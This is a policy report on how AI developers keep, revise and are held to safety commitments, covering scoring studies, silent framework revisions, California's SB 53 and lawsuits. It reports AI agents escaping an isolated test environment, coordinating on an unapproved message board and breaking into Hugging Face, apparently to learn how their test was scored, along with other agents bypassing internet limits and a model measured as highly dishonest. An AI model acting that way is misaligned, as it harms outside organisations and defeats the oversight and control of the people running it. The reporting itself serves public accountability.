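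The mean score was 53.3% and the median 50%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, just ahead of Anthropic with 80%. Apple came last with 13.3%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places.

Companies did worst on securing model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. The average score for this commitment is 17% in the paper's abstract but 22.9% in its results. Palantir has a score of zero in the text but 100% in the table, which accounts for the whole difference.

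These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ a lot from what they did. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly. A company that guards its model weights well but publishes nothing about it gets a zero, even though the company may be right to withhold details that would help a thief. Other scores are too generous. Fourteen of the 16 companies got full marks for labelling AI-made sound and pictures, but only half of the 16 build models that produce either. Meta earned the child-protection point for working with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some abuse.

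All 16 companies described what their models can do, which also advertises the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had tested for every kind of risk on the White House's list. Companies may keep the promises that help sales, or they may just publicise those more. Wang and colleagues can't tell which explanation is right, or how much the companies would have done without signing anything. They recommend that future commitments require companies to report publicly what they did.

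In the Seoul commitments of 2024, signatories promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025. This allows a cleaner test, because anyone could check whether they met the deadline. Seven companies, including Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, published their first framework between 3 and 17 February, according to dates collected in *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026). That many companies are unlikely to have finished in the same two weeks by chance, so the promise probably changed what they published, or at least when. But other signatories fell short and faced no penalty. xAI published only a draft, and six more, including Mistral and Zhipu, had still published nothing when Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) checked for *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*.

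Clear breaches of a framework are harder to find. In one example from Stelling and colleagues, xAI released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a model card, the document that usually describes a model's tests and limits, although the company had said in its framework that it would share evaluation results. The best-known dispute, over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, came in 2026, after California law had begun requiring large developers to follow their frameworks.

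### Promises too loose to break

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a French nonprofit that works on AI risk management, compared twelve companies' frameworks with 65 criteria drawn from how industries such as aviation and nuclear power manage risk. They weighted each criterion and scored each framework on it from 0 to 100%, giving a firm "we will" a higher score than "we may consider". The criteria fall into four areas that count equally: finding risks, analysing them, reducing them, and deciding who is responsible.

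Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. The scores are low partly because the researchers chose a demanding standard that no AI company had agreed to meet. But a company could have scored 54%, three times the median, by copying the best text on each criterion from the frameworks companies had already published.

The frameworks are vaguest about the promises that would be hardest to keep. Most use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" when they discuss pausing development. A company that promises only to consider a pause can keep that promise by considering one briefly and then carrying on. No company reached 25% on stating how much risk it would tolerate in terms that an outsider could check. OpenAI's framework leaves the final decision, including whether to accept the remaining risk, to the company's leaders.

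SaferAI graded only the text of each company's framework, so a company would score well for a good document that everybody ignores and badly for a thin one, however careful its staff. The researchers also checked whether a framework describes a process, but not whether the process is any good. They published their reasoning for each score, so readers can dispute it. They disclose that SaferAI helped write the third-placed framework, which belongs to G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates.

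The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers much more than frameworks. Seven outside reviewers gave nine companies American school grades based on 37 indicators in six areas. They worked mainly from public material and from a survey that five of the companies answered. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns for strong action against catastrophic AI risk. Its largest known gift came in 2021 from Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. Elon Musk, whose company xAI the index grades, gave it $10 million in 2015. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several reviewers share the institute's concerns. It also reports that Mistral, which got an F, objected that the grading penalises companies that publish their models' weights.

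| | Wang and colleagues: evidence of keeping White House promises | Stelling and colleagues: strength of the framework's text | Future of Life Institute: overall grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C (2.28) |
| Google | 77% | 20% | C (2.01) |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ (1.32) |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | F (0.65) |

The three rankings are similar, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Companies score higher on all three if they publish a lot about safety, and Anthropic and OpenAI publish the most.

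The index is also a poor guide to whether promises are getting weaker. Anthropic scored 2.64 in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) and 2.66 a year later, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind each rose by about a fifth of a point. Yet according to Axios, the 2026 reviewers concluded that these three companies and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause, and called this "moving the goalposts". The institute changed its indicators between editions, and a company can offset a weaker promise with better research or fuller reports. One has to compare the old and new texts to see whether a promise has weakened.

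### How companies rewrite their frameworks

Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected every public version of the twelve companies' frameworks that was still available, and whatever the companies had published about their revisions. Seven companies had more than one version. Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions in full and traced 710 commitments, including new ones.

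A change counts as material if it affects what a commitment covers, what triggers it, who must act, how firm it is, what the company discloses or what happens next. A new commitment counts too. Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the company's own account of the revision would learn about the change. There are three possible answers:

- Announced. Meta's list of changes says that its measure for high-risk models went from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".
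- Partly announced. Microsoft used to discuss improvements to its framework every six months and now does so at least every twelve. It told readers that it was adjusting the schedule to fit its legal obligations, but not that reviews would become rarer.
- Silent. OpenAI dropped a promise to keep enabling outside research and government access for model releases, and none of the twelve items in its list of changes mentions this.

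If M is the number of material changes, P the number that the company partly announced and S the number that it left silent, then

strict silent revision rate = (S + P) / M

lenient silent revision rate = S / M

Zhu found 32 material changes, for example, in Google DeepMind's September 2025 revision from version 2.0 to 3.0. DeepMind weakened, removed or moved 17 commitments, strengthened seven and added eight. Its blog post announced eight of the changes, partly announced 11 and left out 13. The share of changes that went unannounced is 75% by the strict measure, which includes those partly announced, and 41% by the lenient measure, which doesn't.

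One of the 11 is about AI that speeds up AI research. Version 2.0 set a threshold at progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". Version 3.0 compares progress with "historical rates" and gives no number. The blog post said that DeepMind had sharpened its definitions but didn't mention that it had removed the figure. Stelling and colleagues also noticed that version 2.0 named three councils that would oversee decisions, while version 3.0 refers to an "appropriate governance function". Version 2.0 said that DeepMind "will" update its safety arguments for a model, and version 3.0 says that it "may". DeepMind fully announced three of the seven strengthened commitments and none of the 17 weakened ones.

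Eight of the twelve revisions came with some account of what had changed. xAI made the other four and explained none of them.

| Revision | Material changes | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI beta to 2 | 42 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
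| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft 1 to February 2026 | 21 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% | 25% |

Together these eight revisions made 392 material changes. Under the strict rule, 252 of them (64%) were silent, and under the lenient rule, 118 (30%) were. The other 134 changes that were silent under the strict rule were ones where the company mentioned the general subject without identifying the change.

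Longer explanations didn't help much. Anthropic published more than 14,000 words about version 3.0 of its policy, by far the longest account of any revision, but left out 27 changes. It published marked-up copies showing every edit for five smaller revisions, but not for this one, its largest.

Zhu's best-known result is probably that 75% of the changes to existing commitments (230 of 306) weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. This figure covers all twelve revisions, including xAI's, but excludes 173 commitments that companies added. If each addition counts as a strengthening, that share falls to 48%, and the frameworks appear to have been extended about as much as they were eroded. Which figure is fairer depends on what the new commitments are worth, since a promise to publish another report doesn't make up for a lost promise to stop.

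Companies also seemed less open about weakenings than about strengthenings. Under the strict rule, 70% of weakenings were silent, against 52% of strengthenings. Under the lenient rule, the figures were 33% and 30%, a gap that could easily be chance. So companies were about as likely to omit a strengthening altogether as a weakening, but when they mentioned a weakening, they were more likely to be vague about it. Even this difference rests on only 54 strengthenings, and four of the eight revisions contained four or fewer strengthenings each.

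A larger weakness is that Zhu was the only human involved in the coding. Claude models made the first pass and all the later checks, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, wrote two of the eight revisions. When two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 changes, they agreed closely with Zhu on which changes were material. On whether the company had announced a change, agreement was about 0.6 on a scale where 1 is perfect, below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions. After Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%, while the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. The strict rate is therefore safer to quote, though it drops to 49% if changed sections are counted instead of single commitments. Nobody has made the same calculation for another industry, so it is hard to say whether 64% is unusual.

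The companies published the new versions after these "silent" changes, so anyone could compare them with the old ones, but a change is harder to notice when the version number stays the same. Zhu found nine files that companies had replaced in this way, mostly to fix typos or links. But in March 2025 Meta cut words from the sentence that sets its framework's scope, so the framework no longer covered models that only match the best existing ones.

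### Erosion or learning

On one reading of this record, companies keep promises until keeping them would hurt their business. Promises to pause are the best evidence. Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise in version 3.0 of its safety policy, citing competition. OpenAI's April 2025 policy allows it to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable ones. Version 3.0 of DeepMind's policy lets it consider how little its own model would add to the risk from competitors' models. These provisions depend on what rivals do, not on new evidence that a danger is smaller than the company thought.

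Another reading is that the first frameworks were guesses and companies were right to correct them. Nobody had built safeguards for such models in 2023, and a threshold such as "2x" is useless if nobody can measure it. Meta's old rule would have kept a high-risk model off the market. Its new rule allows a release if Meta has strong evidence that its safeguards withstand attack, which could be sensible if safeguards have improved. DeepMind's April 2026 revision strengthened more commitments than it weakened, which suggests that companies don't only loosen their frameworks. Companies have also kept some costly promises. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI added protections against biological weapons that their frameworks called for.

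Developers are still learning, which explains some gaps in their frameworks better than others. Vague thresholds are partly excusable because methods for measuring how dangerous a model is are still immature. But internal audits don't depend on new science, and banks and airlines have had internal auditors for decades. Seven of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues read didn't provide for any internal audit.

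Data on what each commitment would cost the company could separate the two readings. Zhu recorded the subject of each commitment but not its cost. Researchers could ask experts to estimate these costs, without telling them which commitments were kept, and then check whether companies dropped the expensive ones first. If companies are mostly learning, cost should have little effect on which commitments they dropped, after accounting for how uncertain the science was.

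What replaces a dropped commitment can also suggest why the company dropped it. A company that finds a test unreliable should want a better one. xAI had promised not to release a model that was dishonest in half or more of the cases on the MASK test, which was already a generous limit. In June 2026 it replaced this promise with a general statement that it would judge whether risks were acceptable, and gave no reason. Changes like this look more like a company keeping its options open than one that has learned something.

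The timing of changes is more ambiguous. In August 2025, the final version of xAI's framework left out capability thresholds that had been in the draft. According to Stelling and colleagues, Grok 4, released a month earlier, had already exceeded the draft's threshold for hacking. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed a security standard so that it no longer covered some sophisticated insiders, eight days before releasing the first model protected under it. Both changes were convenient, but a company also learns most about a safeguard when it first has to build it, so honest corrections will tend to come just before a release too. Distinguishing honest corrections from merely convenient ones would require dated internal records showing whether the engineers' doubts came before or after the release schedule.

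The evidence suggests that developers' promises to pause have eroded, because the companies link the changes to their rivals in their own texts. The public record isn't enough to determine whether most other commitments have eroded too.

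## Whether a legal duty changes conduct or only documents

Until the end of 2025, an American developer that ignored its own safety framework mostly risked embarrassment. Since 1 January 2026 it has also risked a lawsuit from California's attorney general, and since 2 August the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties for the most capable models. So 2026 is the first year when anyone can compare developers' conduct with and without a legal duty. The comparison is rough, because models also became much better at hacking that year and some attacked real organisations.

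### Two documents instead of one

The law changed documents before it took effect. Late in 2025 Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53 and kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, describes the new framework as significantly thinner and says it sorts risks into tiers without attaching binding safeguards to them. She writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety promises and has accused several companies of breaking them.

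Suppose the voluntary policy says that an outside laboratory will test every new model, while the compliance framework says that the company will use outside testers where appropriate. If the company skipped the test, it would still have followed the framework, as SB 53 requires. The attorney general would have a case only if the company misled people, for example by claiming it had done the test. Most of Anthropic's detailed promises are therefore not legally binding, since they appear in its voluntary policy and not in its compliance framework, which is mostly vague.

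Anthropic's promise to pause was in its voluntary policy, so SB 53's duty to follow the legally required framework did not apply when the company dropped the promise in February 2026. SB 53 would have allowed the change even if the promise had been in that framework, because a company may weaken its framework as long as it publishes its reasons.

There is a reasonable case for keeping two documents. A company that can be sued over every sentence will hesitate to make experimental commitments, and a voluntary policy lets it try them. If California had required a single document, Anthropic might have published only the thin one. Gallagher expects other developers to copy the arrangement because Anthropic has the strongest reputation for safety, but one company's choice is too little evidence to tell whether they will.

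In a smaller example, Microsoft cited its legal obligations when it switched from reviewing its framework every six months to reviewing it yearly. SB 53 requires only a yearly review, so a legal minimum seems to have replaced a stricter practice.

California's law raised the minimum that large developers must disclose. In July 2025, xAI could release Grok 4 without any document on its tests, and nobody could sue over it. A large developer that did the same in California in 2026 would be breaking the law. The effect of the EU's Code of Practice is harder to judge, because signatories send their fullest reports on each model to the AI Office in Brussels rather than publishing them.

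### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

Five weeks after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) called it the company's first launch treated as "High" capability in cybersecurity. OpenAI had no proof that the model was that capable, but could not rule it out because the model had passed the thresholds on all three of the company's hacking tests. As a precaution, OpenAI added layers of protection, which the card describes as designed to disrupt people who want to use the model for attacks.

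The dispute was about the separate safeguards against misalignment in OpenAI's framework, which are meant to catch a model that deceives its developer, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do. The Midas Project alleged that a "High" rating in cybersecurity required these safeguards too, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before the release. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, so the group said that OpenAI might have broken the law.

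OpenAI denied the violation, saying that the extra safeguards were necessary only when strong hacking ability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The company believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy. It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the intent in the system card.

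Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, read the documents and found no ambiguity in what the framework required. He thought OpenAI was blaming the wording because it had neither followed its plan nor changed it before the release. Gallagher reports that two other outside readers, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, also found the wording clear.

They also disagreed about the model's autonomy. OpenAI said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, so it relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgment. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI's previous, less advanced model already had the top score on a benchmark of autonomous work. OpenAI had treated its uncertainty about hacking as a reason for more safeguards, but not its uncertainty about autonomy. In OpenAI's defence, the model had scored above the company's thresholds on the hacking tests but apparently not on the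 autonomy tests.

Commercial pressure may explain such cases. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's first safety policy, as saying that the old policy created "enormous" pressure to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities, because slowing down would be commercially devastating. He did not think this had led Anthropic to make unreasonable calls. A law that makes frameworks binding adds to this pressure, since a company that concludes its model is below a threshold has nothing further to comply with.

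The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No penalty over the model is publicly known. SB 53's good-faith exemption covers statements but not the separate duty to follow the framework, so OpenAI could have sincerely believed its reading and still have broken the law if a judge found that reading wrong.

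OpenAI could also have easily avoided the argument by amending its framework before the release and publishing its reasons. Either it was sure of its reading, or it did not think the new law was worth the trouble. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 lets a company choose its own plan and change it at will.

A week later the Midas Project questioned a release by Google. On 12 February Google updated "Deep Think", a mode of its Gemini 3 model that spends longer on hard problems. The updated mode scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". A spokesperson first said that the evaluations of the older model applied, then that Google had run additional ones. Seven days after the update,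 Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers, without direct proof, that the updated mode was already running on the new model. If she is right, SB 53 probably required a report from Google a week earlier.

xAI had made a similar argument before the law took effect. In August 2025, a week after publishing its rule about the MASK honesty test, it released a coding model with a 71.9% dishonesty rate on that test, explaining that the rule did not apply to a model designed for coding. In February 2026, OpenAI similarly said that a rule which seemed to cover its model did not. Both models stayed on sale. The law's visible effect was that OpenAI also had to defend its conduct as legal, telling Nolan that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53."

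### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of two models in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. From 11 to 13 July, agents running on these models got out and broke into Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board nobody had approved. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the main purpose of the attack was apparently to find out how the test was scored.

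Hugging Face made the break-in public on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company found on 20 July that its agents were the likely attackers. It announced this the next day.

Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reported that some experts again doubted whether OpenAI had properly put its misalignment safeguards in place, this time for models it used in-house. The February dispute was about the same safeguards. The new doubts make that dispute seem less like a disagreement over wording, though they don't show that the safeguards would have stopped the attack.

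SB 53 was in force, but it did not clearly require OpenAI to report the attack to the state, because nobody died or was hurt. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, cites a Politico report that the incident fell outside both the disclosure and enforcement rules. A lawyer might invoke the act's clause on models that deceive their developer, but would have to show that the deception materially raised the risk of a catastrophe.

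OpenAI disclosed the attack anyway, a day after tracing it and well inside SB 53's 15-day limit. This is weaker evidence for voluntary norms than it looks, because the victim had already gone public and was likely to learn who the attacker was. Anthropic could more easily have stayed silent, but on 30 July it disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, according to the Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Meta reported a similar escape around the same time. SB 53 did not clearly require any of these disclosures.

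A wider definition of an incident would have made the reports compulsory, but they would not have come much earlier. Deadlines start when a company discovers an incident, and the companies discovered theirs late. California says that OpenAI's models also reached non-public data on Australian government websites in June, an episode the press reported only in September. To get earlier reports, a law has to make developers watch their models closely during training and testing. OpenAI itself asked California to impose such a duty in August. The legislature had not changed SB 53 by 1 December, so a repeat of the July attack would have raised the same doubts about whether the developer had to report it.

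### What the companies stopped, and why

Within three months of the attack, OpenAI and Anthropic had stopped or held back work at least five times.

- On 7 August OpenAI said that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached "Critical" capability in cybersecurity. It paused internal work on the model that did not meet its strengthened controls, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026).
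- On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused, for two weeks, the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and gets rewarded for success. Its largest planned run of this kind stayed on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).
- On 31 August Anthropic said, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.
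- By 25 September OpenAI had paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. It said that it would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards.
- On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within the limits that people set for it, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

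The reasons given for these decisions concern what models had done or might do, and no regulator is reported to have ordered any of them. Press reports attribute the September pause to different incidents. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) traces it to an agent that got around limits on its internet access on 20 September. The Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer.

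OpenAI's first August pause is the most likely example of SB 53 having an effect. Since January, the law has required the company to follow its framework's rule on safeguards during the development of "Critical" models. On 1 September, OpenAI classified Astra as its first "Critical" model and gave only a small group of testers access to its full hacking abilities. But the rule is older than the law. In February, when the law was already in force, OpenAI interpreted another of its rules narrowly, whereas in August it acted on only a possibility. The attack on Hugging Face came between the two decisions and probably explains more of the change than the law does.

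Officials may still have influenced the pauses without ordering them. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation only around the start of September, after the first pauses. But Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), a summary of Politico's reporting, notes that when Bonta cleared OpenAI's restructuring in 2025, the company signed a binding agreement on security. Among other things, the agreement required an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model. Bonta also said that his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start". OpenAI's managers were very likely thinking about him when they decided to pause.

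OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence that caution changed what a company sold. The press reported both the planned release month and a reason from inside the company, and delaying a release gives up revenue. But the report relies on a newspaper's sources, and OpenAI gave up an update, not its newest flagship. It had begun rolling out that model, GPT-6 Astra, only weeks earlier and kept it on the market.

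The 19-day federal shutdown of Anthropic's frontier models is still the only clear case of a government halting models in 2026. Federal officials could keep a product off the market, but SB 53 gives no one that power.

### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026 Bonta, the California Attorney General, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It says that the company missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. It also alleges that OpenAI violated its own policies and misled the public about how carefully it ran such tests.

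The state claims that OpenAI violated California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and created a public nuisance, meaning a harm that affects a whole community or a considerable number of people. The caption cites only these two laws, and the complaint's introduction does not mention SB 53. SB 53 could still be relevant, because a business practice that breaks another statute can be "unlawful" under the Unfair Competition Law.

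OpenAI has admitted to more than 80 episodes in which it lost control of agents under test, according to the complaint. Bonta called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents" when he announced the suit, but IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that these are cases the company itself reported, not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been trivial. The state says it can't tell, because OpenAI answered its subpoenas with blog posts, public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

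OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has found, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He said the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general and would continue to. In Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he said that since July OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from instructions. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* adds that the company had called the attack a "warning shot" and promised more isolated test environments and significantly more spending on ways to intervene quickly.

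If OpenAI did all this, it changed its safeguards and spending before the lawsuit. Most of the evidence that it did so is the company's own statements. No court has yet ruled on whether OpenAI broke any law.

### What general law can reach

Legislators who write a disclosure law have to predict what will go wrong. California's legislators listed stolen models, mass casualties and loss of control that injures someone, but the first big incident was a break-in that hurt nobody. The Unfair Competition Law doesn't need such a list. It applies to a misleading statement about safety wherever a company makes it, including in a blog post or a voluntary policy. This reduces the advantage of keeping a voluntary policy separate from the compliance framework. If Anthropic leaves a promise out of its compliance framework, the promise can't support a claim that the company broke that framework, but it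 might support a claim that the company deceived the public.

A public nuisance claim goes further because it does not require a false statement or a broken promise, so a company could lose even if it had been completely candid about a reckless test. The state argues instead that the possible harm to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the social value of unsafe testing.

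Bonta is also seeking broader remedies than SB 53's fines of up to $1 million per violation. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change how it works, pay back money it gained through unfair practices and give up profits from them. If he wins, a court could forbid certain tests until OpenAI has adequate monitoring. That would come close to the power to stop a model, which SB 53 does not provide.

The fines sound tiny, at $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations and fined both named defendants for each, the total would be

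80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

That is less than half of one maximum fine under SB 53. But courts can count misleading communications instead. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 violations. Nobody knows how a judge would count violations in this case, but if a court found that OpenAI had misled people a million times, the maximum would be $2.5 billion for each defendant.

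Private groups can also sue under the Unfair Competition Law, whereas only the attorney general can sue for SB 53's penalties. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), dated four days before the state's suit, names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies as defendants. Irreplaceable and three other advocacy groups argue that the developers have no reliable way to control their systems and "must be stopped". They quote the companies' warnings about human extinction as evidence. Private plaintiffs must show that they lost money or property because of the challenged practice, which could be difficult for groups whose main fear is a future catastrophe.

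General law is slow, though, and gives companies little guidance. In California's best-known public nuisance case of recent decades, Santa Clara County sued makers of lead paint in 2000, and the companies settled for $305 million in 2019. Even a case half as long against an AI developer would outlast several generations of models. The rule is also hard to obey because nobody has spelled it out. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) quotes Bonta as saying, "Don't build or test things that can hurt people without proper safeguards." No court has decided which safeguards are proper for a test of 1,200 hacking agents.

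Disclosure and general law can strengthen each other. A prosecutor can compare a company's published framework with what the company did, and victims can learn from incident reports whom to sue. But publication can make a company's lawyers nervous. OpenAI published unusually detailed reports on the July attack, and the state dismisses OpenAI's statements as "self-serving" in its complaint. Another developer might conclude that it should publish less. A legal duty to report incidents helps because a company can't then protect itself by saying nothing.

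### Other enforcers

Other American authorities are using the same kind of law. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a letter in which 15 states say that OpenAI may have violated consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes. At least eight states had already sued OpenAI over ChatGPT, but those cases concern harm to its users. The first, described in the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, alleges that the company concealed serious risks from customers, including children. A win would make OpenAI more careful about its products but wouldn't necessarily change how it tests unreleased models.

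The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces national consumer-protection law, is investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories. An official confirmed the inquiry on 30 September, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Axios reported that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, so the attack can't have prompted it. An investigation may make companies more careful while it lasts, but it does not establish that any of them broke the law.

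New York's new AI office will have no record to judge until the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its power to demand further reports would then let it ask about break-ins that injure nobody.

By the start of December 2026, the European Commission had held its enforcement powers for only four months, and its earlier cases suggest that fines will be a poor measure of its influence for some time. It opened formal proceedings against X, Elon Musk's social network, under the EU's Digital Services Act in December 2023 and imposed its first fine two years later. The Commission requests documents and issues private warnings long before it imposes a fine, and outsiders may never hear of them.

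Some of SB 53's effects would be invisible to outsiders for a similar reason. A company may have run an extra test in 2026 because its lawyers insisted, or told the Office of Emergency Services about a danger in a confidential summary and then fixed it. The table covers the changes that outsiders could see.

| Change in 2026 | Likely main cause | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic operates under a separate compliance framework | SB 53 | Strong for the document; no sign that it changed tests or safeguards |
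| Microsoft reviews its framework yearly instead of twice a year | Legal duties, by its own account | Strong, but the change is a weakening |
| OpenAI adds safeguards against misuse to GPT-5.3-Codex | Company policy from before SB 53 | Moderate; the law made ignoring the policy riskier |
| Anthropic's frontier models go offline for 19 days | Federal order | Strong |
| OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclose break-ins by their models | The incidents, and publicity from Hugging Face | Moderate; SB 53 did not clearly require the reports |
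| OpenAI pauses some work on Astra, then limits access to its hacking abilities | Company policy, applied more strictly after the July attack | Moderate; SB 53 may have contributed |
| OpenAI and Anthropic pause some training in August | Incidents | Fairly strong on timing; fear of regulators may have contributed |
| OpenAI pauses work on its most capable models in September | Incidents | Fairly strong, though accounts differ on which incident |
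| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Results of internal tests | Fairly strong, but it rests on press reports |
| OpenAI strengthens its test environments and monitoring | The July attack | Moderate; mostly the company's own account |

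## Whether outsiders can check what developers claim

OpenAI says it has strengthened its test environments since July, but customers, journalists and most officials cannot confirm this. Every kind of law has this problem. Under a disclosure law, a prosecutor has to discover that a statement is false before suing over it. A state safety standard requires someone competent to find out whether a model meets it. The White House Accord relies on auditors, and a treaty to slow AI development would rely on inspectors.

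Even a large fine deters little if nobody is likely to notice the breach. With a 1% chance of discovery, a $1.4 billion fine has an expected cost of $14 million, and a company could save far more than that by skipping an expensive safeguard.

### What a checker needs

To check a developer's claims, outsiders need to use the model before its release, read the company's internal records, employ people who understand both, and be free to publish unfavorable findings.

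The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and the research groups METR, Apollo Research and FAR.AI already test models early under voluntary agreements with developers. According to *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026), this access mostly lets testers give a model tasks and watch what it does, without examining its internal workings. The European Commission can demand access to models sold in the EU, but SB 53 gives California no such power.

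Internal records are harder to get. METR needed records from inside the test to count the messages that OpenAI's agents exchanged before the Hugging Face attack. Financial auditors routinely use a client's private records, but outside assessors seldom see much of an AI company's records. Even California's attorney general says that OpenAI answered his subpoenas largely with public information and redacted messages.

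Expert staff are scarce, partly because the same people can work for the developers. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, and his colleagues warn in their guidelines that evaluating AI takes experts in fields from cybersecurity and physical safety to mental health (Jefferson Public Radio, *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, 2026). A small firm is unlikely to have experts in all these fields.

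Evaluators can publish criticism, but they have reasons to soften it. Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan told Jefferson Public Radio that some evaluators admit to being careful about what they say because they hope the companies will invite them back. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October 2026 that auditors feel "soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI laboratories, according to CalMatters. In September, more than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter asking each developer to leave evaluators full editorial control and to give several evaluation groups the same access as its own safety staff.

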